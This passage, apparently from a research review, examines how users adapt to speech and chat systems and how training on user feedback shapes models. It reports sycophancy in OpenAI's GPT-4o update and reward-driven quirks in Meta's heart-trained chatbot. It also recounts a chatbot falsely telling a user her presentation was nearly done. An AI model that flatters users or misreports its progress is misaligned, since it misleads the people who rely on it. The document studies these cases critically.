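Other users had low expectations from the start. Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, studied 30 Black older adults in lower-income areas who tried asking a Google Home speaker about health. Many said beforehand that it would not understand them, and for many of them the trial confirmed this. They compared the experience to the code-switching they had done with people for decades. Their doubts about the speaker came from a lifetime of dealing with people and institutions, but researchers who surveyed them only after a year of use could easily have attributed those doubts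 to the device. Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities*, cite another study of African American elders who did not expect voice assistants to understand their speech or to know much about their communities.

When a question failed, some of Harrington and colleagues' participants rephrased it, but many dropped it and asked about something else. When they asked questions that concerned their identity, such as how many people of colour had caught the coronavirus, the device often replied that it did not understand. If a person then asks about the weather, anyone who reads the logs will find a successful weather request and a failed request that nobody may ever decipher.

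Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 19 speakers of African American English, and a few of them came closer to no longer wanting something. One had used Siri to send messages, but it got the words and the context wrong so often that this person no longer wanted to use it and did not "care to". What this person wanted from a product changed, but they presumably still want to send messages, and nothing in the interview suggests that they would turn down a version that worked. Not everyone adjusts. In *It's not a representation of me*, a study of synthetic voices, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) found that switching accents was common among their participants, but ten of them resisted changing how they spoke.

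A survey can separate wants from expectations if it asks about both. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call it digital resignation when people want control over what companies know about them but feel unable to get it. A survey on voice assistants could similarly ask "Would you like your voice assistant to understand your dialect?" and "Do you think it ever will?"

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave 104 Black Americans seven situations and asked which variety of English a chat model should use in each. Participants mostly wanted mainstream English or the option to switch. They leaned towards mainstream English for emails and other formal settings, and were more open to African American English in casual ones such as text messages. One of Cunningham and colleagues' interviewees makes the same distinction with auto-correct, keeping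 it off for texts but loving it for emails.

The participants don't want a model to use their dialect everywhere, so a model that writes a job application in mainstream English may be doing what they want. That preference may itself be an adaptation, since employers and schools have long penalised African American English, and the survey can't show what people would choose without that penalty. The questions were also about how a model should write, and someone who wants formal emails may still want to dictate them in her own dialect.

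Researchers would have to question the same people more than once to see their expectations or wants fall. They could question new owners of a voice assistant before they first switch it on and again after six months, then give half of them a much better speech recogniser. Owners who had changed how they spoke only to be understood should drift back to their usual speech, but those who no longer wanted the assistant to understand their dialect would have no reason to.

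### English as the working language

People whose language a chat model handles poorly can often switch to English. In *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier*, Prather, Leinonen and colleagues (2024) asked programming students to write prompts in Arabic, Chinese or Portuguese instead. The students saw a task, such as shifting every letter in a word by two places, and had to describe it well enough for a model to write working code. About 18 per cent of the Portuguese prompts succeeded, compared with 15 per cent of the Chinese prompts and 5 per cent of the Arabic ones. The groups also differed in experience and in the programming language they used, so how well the model handles each language may explain only part of the gap.

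Afterwards, many of the Arabic and Chinese speakers said that they could express themselves better in their own language but that the model understood English better. The Portuguese speakers seldom mentioned this trade-off. Choosing English for this reason looks like accommodation, because the students still valued what they had to give up. But they also had reasons for using English that were unrelated to the model's failings. Programming languages and tutorials are mostly in English, and one student said that working in their own language felt like translating thoughts. Another found that English took longer but required a more careful description. Both might well keep using English even if the model handled Chinese perfectly.

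The experiment can't show how many students would choose English on their own, because the researchers told them not to and removed the prompts of anyone who used only English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined ordinary use among far more people, drawing on 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries had with Microsoft's Copilot between April and September 2024. English was strongly over-represented in Asian and African countries, and languages that models handled badly were especially rare.

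Daepp and Slaughter conclude that people rely on English when a model supports their own language poorly. That is plausible, but a different mix of users could produce the same pattern. In a country where few people speak English, those few may be the first to try a chatbot, and the rest may stay away or leave after one bad answer. The sample would miss them because it excludes anyone with fewer than five conversations. Daepp and Slaughter also cite an estimate that adoption in countries where poorly supported languages predominate is 20 per cent lower than their wealth, population and internet access would predict, which suggests that at least some would-be users are missing from the sample.

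People who switch to English can get worse answers and may not notice. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 models on English prompts that made the same requests with different degrees of fluency. The models mostly did not copy spelling mistakes, but less fluent prompts got worse answers, and prompts with poor organisation or vocabulary got answers that were weak in the same respects. Improving a single aspect of fluency by one point out of four raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These differences are small, but a learner whose English is weak in several ways would lose something on each. The less fluent prompts were a model's translations from Chinese, so real learners may get somewhat better or worse results.

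Even people who write English well can sometimes get better answers in another language. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of everyday situations in different cultures, a system answered 36.4 per cent of the questions correctly in English translation, 8.08 per cent lower than its accuracy on the originals. A user who learned from programming that English works best may get poorer answers by using it out of habit to ask about a local wedding custom.

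Models have improved a great deal since 2024, which creates a natural test of why students wrote in English. If they did so only because the model understood it better, they should return to Arabic as the model's Arabic improves. Students who continue in English may have come to prefer it, or may not have tried Arabic again.

### Errors that people put up with

Dialect speakers in Liang and Wassink's survey mostly kept their expectations and changed their behaviour. Some regular chatbot users have instead lowered their expectations without changing how they use the chatbot. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. A medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered, after a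 long exchange, that it had invented a key figure. He was angry but used it no more cautiously afterwards, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

Beacock and colleagues attribute this tolerance to what people feel they gain. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it told her several times the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, she had nothing and had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she also credited chatbots with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

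Both still seem to want correct answers, but they have accepted a trade-off. The student's low opinion of chatbots may simply be accurate, and calling it a lowered expectation would require knowing what he expected when he started. The researchers also recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had quit because they found the errors intolerable.

The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives. One woman worked several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She described the chatbot as her personal trainer, nutritionist and adviser. Her case resembles adaptation under deprivation more closely than the student's does, because human advice was harder for her to get. But she reported a benefit, which doesn't show that she had come to prefer the chatbot. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask whether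 she would still choose it over a friend with time to listen.

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes data on students who gradually stopped using the chatbot. The study covers 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT over more than a year. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted a student's return the following week better than any completed task did. The researchers think students find it rewarding when the system acknowledges a mistake and repairs it. But chat models may apologise mostly after complaints, and the students who bother to complain may be those who already intend to keep using the system.

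Students who revised their prompts, asked for clarification or expressed frustration were more likely to leave. Disappointed users who make the extra effort that Liu and colleagues saw may therefore often be about to give up.

### What reaches the training data

Accommodation can make a recogniser look better than it is. Suppose that it fails on 40 per cent of requests in a dialect and on 10 per cent of requests in careful standard speech. If the dialect speakers learn to use careful speech for four requests in five, their failure rate in the log will be

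0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 per cent

An engineer who compared this with last year's 40 per cent would think the recogniser had improved a lot, although it had not changed.

When dialect speakers leave, the gap in the data widens. Say that a fifth of the product's 1,000 users speak the dialect and half of those speakers leave. If all the remaining users make the same number of requests, and the 100 dialect speakers among them use their natural speech for one in five, the dialect will account for only about 2 per cent of requests. A recogniser trained on those requests has few examples of the dialect to learn from, which gives its speakers further reason to avoid using the dialect. The speech they use instead may not be a good sample of the standard language either. Mengesha and colleagues cite a finding that people draw out their vowels when they repeat something Siri has misheard.

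An Arabic speaker who writes prompts in English adds to the evidence of demand for English, and the developer sees one fewer reason to improve the model's Arabic. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of exchanges with chat models. English accounted for 76.3 per cent of the conversations and an estimated 25.9 per cent of internet users; for Chinese, the figures were 1.8 and 19.4 per cent. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. The sample is skewed towards English, but it doesn't show how many of the people who wrote in English would have preferred another language.

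None of these studies tests whether adjusted speech, English prompts or the absence of former users affects a trained model, so the claim that they do rests on arithmetic and inference. One of Cunningham and colleagues' interviewees believes this has happened, saying that Alexa is "learning from everybody, just not me", but users cannot check. Researchers could test it by recording the same dialect speakers talking to a friend and to an assistant that keeps mishearing them, training one speech recogniser on each set of recordings, and testing both on new conversations. To include the effect of people quitting, they could train a third recogniser without the speakers who said they would have given up.

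Usage logs can still show what people meant even when they adapt their speech to a system. When a request fails and the same person makes a successful one a few seconds later, the second often makes clear what the first one meant, and engineers could use the pair to train the recogniser on the dialect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that evaluations should count how often people correct a system, type what they had tried to say, or code-switch. These methods depend on people trying again themselves. One interviewee no longer talks to the Google Home and lets a daughter do it, so the log records the daughter's voice instead.

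## Chat models trained on the feedback of their own users

A music service can play jazz to one listener and chart music to another, but a company that runs a chat model usually offers the same model to everybody. If it trains the model on users' ratings, each person's ratings affect the answers other users get. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like cheerful answers and 400 like dry ones. A recommender could send each group what it liked, but a chat model trained to get the best average rating with a single style would write cheerfully for everyone.

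Each of the 400 may still see as wide a range of topics and ideas as before. But variety has narrowed across the population, which now gets answers in one manner instead of two. Some of the 400 may come to like cheerful answers, while others may put up with them or leave. If users leave, the company also loses their ratings.

ChatGPT users can choose a tone such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). But these settings adjust a shared model, and many people probably never touch them. In April 2025 OpenAI conceded that no single default could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

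### What a heart means

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chat model on its users' reactions. People using the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to an answer, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained versions of the chatbot on a weighted mix of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them than the version that gave them no weight, or about 1.28 per thousand messages.

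The answers became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The average helpfulness score, from a separate reward model trained on annotators' choices, fell by 16 per cent. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who had only typed "ok".

The training data explain the goodbyes. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Those users probably meant the heart as thanks for the whole conversation, but training rewarded the model for saying goodbye.

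The reward model nevertheless forecast hearts accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes, and Han and colleagues suggest using it, along with other checks, to block versions that would get fewer hearts. But accurate forecasts do not show that a system gives people what suits them best, since the music service that never offered jazz also made accurate forecasts. Hearts also come disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, so people who use the chatbot in these ways have an outsized influence on its tone with other users, such as someone asking about a tax form.

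This is good evidence for the part of the loop in which the model learns from its users. The researchers did not test whether users came to like the more cheerful tone, or train another version on users' reactions to this one.

### An update that testers liked

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI added to its training in April 2025 had a similar effect on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

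Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, describe how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers tested several candidates on a sample of users. The users preferred the answers of a candidate that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI trusted the test results and finished releasing HH on 25 April. Complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

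Testers liked a version that the public complained about. Perhaps the people who complained were not typical, and most users would have gone on enjoying the flattery. Or perhaps flattery is pleasant at first but becomes tiresome with repetition, in which case a thumbs-up after a single answer doesn't measure how much users will like the model over time. OpenAI's admission that it had relied too much on short-term feedback fits the second explanation, but the company has not published data that would show which is correct.

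Neither explanation requires anyone's tastes to have changed, and a few days would hardly have been enough for that. The case is about learning from ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the shift to the weight given to exchanges that users had liked, while OpenAI itself says only that user feedback had probably amplified it. The correction came from staff who had found the model slightly "off" and users who complained in public, rather than from the ratings. People who quietly stopped using ChatGPT that weekend contributed to neither the ratings nor the correction.

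OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good. But the flattery continued after the withdrawal, because the company went back to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the "too sycophant-y" ones. GPT-4o remained the default until August, so many people had months to get used to its manner.

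### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating, and some people found it cold. They protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person, who had named the chatbot, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7 against 14.9 per cent). Lai takes this as a sign that the forced switch turned private grievances into a collective protest. However, complaining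 about a lost choice is already close to claiming a right to choose, so the two measures would probably be correlated whatever had caused the protest.

A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers the whole campaign, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts into categories. About 40 per cent of the posts with interpretable content gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each of these posts could count towards two of the reasons in the table.

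| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social values | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had chosen the restored GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and it did so on 13 February. OpenAI said that business and education customers could keep using the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April. According to Wu, on 17 February the company also ended outside developers' access to ChatGPT's latest version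 of GPT-4o, though they could still use an older version from November 2024.

The figure of 0.1 per cent is weaker evidence of low demand than it looks. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, so if the figure covers all users, it includes many who could not have chosen the model. The automatic switching also gave people who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations less reason to select it. The share among users who had the option would be more informative, particularly if OpenAI had also counted how many of them knew they had it.

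### Interests and habits

Some of the demands plainly expressed interests. Lai quotes a person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. People like this had learned the model's quirks and built their work around them. The product had led them to this accommodation, but they still stood to lose the time they had put into it. A long notice period or a good replacement could have met their interest.

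The attachment is harder to judge. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, draws on research about AI companions to suggest that the campaign was a grief reaction rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. But someone can grieve for a model and also be right that the new one writes worse stories. The grief also doesn't show that the attachment was bad for people.

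An experiment provides better evidence about how such attachments form. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chat model that differed in how warm and personal they were. The researchers made the versions by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

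In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. Yet people with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. The researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' mental and social health. They describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", which is also seen in addiction.

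The experiment shows that a chat model's manner can make people attached to it even if they did not choose that manner. It is less clear that the attachment was only a habit. Sadness also rose among people using the cold versions, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. People may feel a little sad when anything they have done for a month ends. The participants also used a different model from GPT-4o, for a few minutes a day and at the researchers' request. Someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year might have gained more from it or become more dependent on it.

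If Dorsey is right, it does not matter that the product formed the attachment. On that view, a person whom GPT-4o helped through bad nights lost something valuable when it was withdrawn, while a person who kept returning to conversations she no longer enjoyed may have lost very little. Bruckner would ask whether users stand by the attachment on reflection. Many posters clearly did, but some had spent months with a model that tended to tell them their feelings and ideas were right, so their endorsement carries less weight.

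We can't tell these people apart by their posts on X. OpenAI could learn more by offering former GPT-4o users unlabelled conversations with that model and a successor over several weeks, and asking them each time how much they enjoyed the conversation and how much they wanted another. Those who still preferred GPT-4o without knowing which model it was would have a good claim that they had lost something besides the model's name.

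An attachment to GPT-4o is not an adaptive preference, because it grew out of what people had rather than what they lacked. Adaptation could have come later, if people stopped wanting GPT-4o because they could no longer get it. Wu found that the number of posts gradually fell after the retirement. The decline might be adaptation, but people may also have given up hope, left ChatGPT, or found that a newer model suited them.

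The campaign influenced later models. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it described GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, as reflecting user feedback on tone and conversational flow. Tastes that people had formed while using one model thus helped shape the style of later ones. This part of the loop ran at least partly through managers' decisions, which commercial pressure also affected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

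### Beliefs that come back as evidence

The GPT-4o case covers less than two years and a single company. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations to study what would happen if people and a chat model kept learning from each other indefinitely.

In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a new measurement, with some random error, and receives the AI's current estimate. The AI receives every user's estimate and combines them, giving each a weight of λ₁. Each user gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the estimate as much as one's own, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it.

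Everyone makes the same mistake, which is to treat what they hear as independent evidence. A user tells the AI what she thinks, the AI includes it in its estimate, and she then takes the estimate as support for her view. With each round trip, this recycled confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If the product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually arrives at the truth. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

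(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and one AI, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At a product of 1.1, the recycled confidence grows by 10% with each round trip, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence per round, so they soon have little effect.

"False" here means only that the value is not exactly right. The group settles on a weighted average of all the measurements, with the earliest counting most. For 100 users and a product of 1.1, the model's equations imply that this average is about as accurate as a plain average of 2,500 measurements, so its typical error is roughly 2 per cent of the error in a single measurement. The greater danger is that the group can no longer learn. If the early measurements shared a flaw, later ones without it would come too late to correct the estimate.

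Large numbers of users do not guarantee lock-in either. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI counts all its users together as one person's worth of evidence, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning users must trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues argue that giving each user a personal model would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their own formula, though, lock-in with a single user requires much more trust, because λ₁λ₂ alone must exceed 1.

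The model describes beliefs that can be true or false. It does not describe tastes, such as a liking for jazz or for cheerful answers, which have no single correct value for the whole group. The double counting still applies to tastes, however. If earlier versions of a chat model have influenced its raters, a developer who treats their ratings as independent evidence of what people want is partly learning from the chat model's own past output.

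In the simulation, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on a topic taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model. They believed this authority was an expert, but it only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one extreme or the other. On whether history would consider the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure for not retiring, the average opinion moved from near the middle of the scale to about 0.9 out of 1.

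The mathematical model explains why the opinions converged but not why they became extreme, since a weighted average of balanced opinions should stay near the middle. The drift toward extremes may come from how the language model rewords opinions, or from how a second model placed them on the scale. The simulated people also received no new outside evidence and had instructions about how much to trust the authority. The researchers accept that all this is much simpler than real life.

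### What people wrote to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over a year through a site that offered both models. They extracted the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, the score is 1 if two concepts typically have nothing in common, 0.5 if they typically share a branch of 100, and 0 if they are identical. They concentrated on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

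The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over time in messages from GPT-4 users but rose in messages from GPT-3.5-turbo users. The researchers suggest that some users may have been discovering how many things a chat model can do, which would increase diversity.

They then looked at the dates when the site switched to a new model version. If retraining on human data narrows what people write, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at those dates. It did at all three switches for which they had data, although the result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update depended on the measure. They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, adjusting for time, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity were lower after updates, but only two differences were statistically significant, and the main measure just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

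Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. An update changes many things at once. A new version may refuse requests that the old one accepted, or handle one task so well that people use it for little else. The researchers also did not observe what OpenAI had used to train each version, so they could not compare versions trained on user data with versions that were not.

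Even a firm result would be about what people write in their messages, not their tastes or values. Someone who asked ChatGPT about religion, abortion and taxes in May but only about taxes in June may hold the same views as before. They may have finished an essay or found a better place to discuss religion. To find out whether their values had changed, researchers would have to ask them outside the chat.

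### Words in the news

Changes in vocabulary also show up well outside chats. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the real ones. The sentences were from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with this meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

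Juzek then counted how often the twenty words that the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1 per cent more common on average, while a comparison set of words that the model used about as often as people do became 4.5 per cent less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. They rose by 71 per cent in German and 25.5 per cent in English, but fell by 33 per cent in Persian. In ten languages with longer records, some of the words had been rising slowly before ChatGPT and rose faster afterwards.

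The figures would look much the same whether journalists had picked up the model's vocabulary or some of the news was machine-written. The model used "emphasize" more than 300 times as often as the human writers did. At that rate, about one machine-written sentence in 1,300 would make the word 25 per cent more common, even if human writers changed nothing. Real machine-written news may overuse the word less, in which case the share would have to be larger. Juzek describes the findings as correlational. The sentences come without information about where they were published, so he cannot separate the two explanations or rule out changes in which websites the collection drew on.

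Speech is better evidence about people, since someone talking without a script presumably chooses her own words. Juzek cites two studies that found a shift towards AI-associated words in spoken English, including unscripted speech. If chat models caused this shift, people have picked up some of the models' vocabulary, though not necessarily because they prefer it.

Who wrote the sentences matters less for the learning link, because recent news used to train a new model will contain "emphasize" more often than news from 2020 did, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

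### What to ask raters, and which raters to ask

To learn what people prefer, a developer has to show them real alternatives. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual method often fails to do this. The paper gives the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the answers that raters compare are secular, the ratings contain no evidence that some people would prefer a religious one. This is another case of censored feedback, but here the missing option is a kind of answer the model rarely writes rather than an item the system never shows.

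The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that expressed different values. Choices varied widely within each country. But when 21 leading models answered the same questions in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the models' answers covered the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included one that expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average.

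As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the figure for traditional values to 60 per cent. Standard training methods then learned people's differing preferences much better, and one model prompted this way provided more useful comparisons than 21 models answering separately. The researchers used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from the five countries, which they published.

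Offering raters varied answers can reveal demand for kinds of answers they rarely see, but it can't restore a preference they have already lost. If a rater has read secular condolences from chat models for three years and now finds religious ones odd, she will choose a secular one even from a varied set. Training on her choice would then influence the answers that new users get.

One response is to recruit raters who have used chat models very little. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, however, people liked the warm versions best in the first conversation, before the novelty had worn off. A company that relied on newcomers would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm manner in the long run. Experienced users may judge that better, but they have had time to become attached. People who have avoided chat models are also becoming less common. A third of the British participants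 had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

Older data have a similar weakness. Ratings from before chat models became popular, or the fixed outside collection in Wei and colleagues' model, would let earlier tastes keep some influence, including those people are glad to have lost. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses flattery that pleases only while it is new, but not adaptation, because people who have adapted to a model may be satisfied with it for years.

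A developer could measure how much this matters by randomly assigning new users to a flattering model or a plain one for several months, then having both groups rate the same varied set of answers. If the ratings differed, the developer could train one model on each group's ratings and check whether the models' answers differed in the same way. Kirk and colleagues' design already includes the random assignment but lacks a final round in which all participants rate the same answers. Switching each group to the other model for a few months and repeating the ratings would show whether people's preferences change back.
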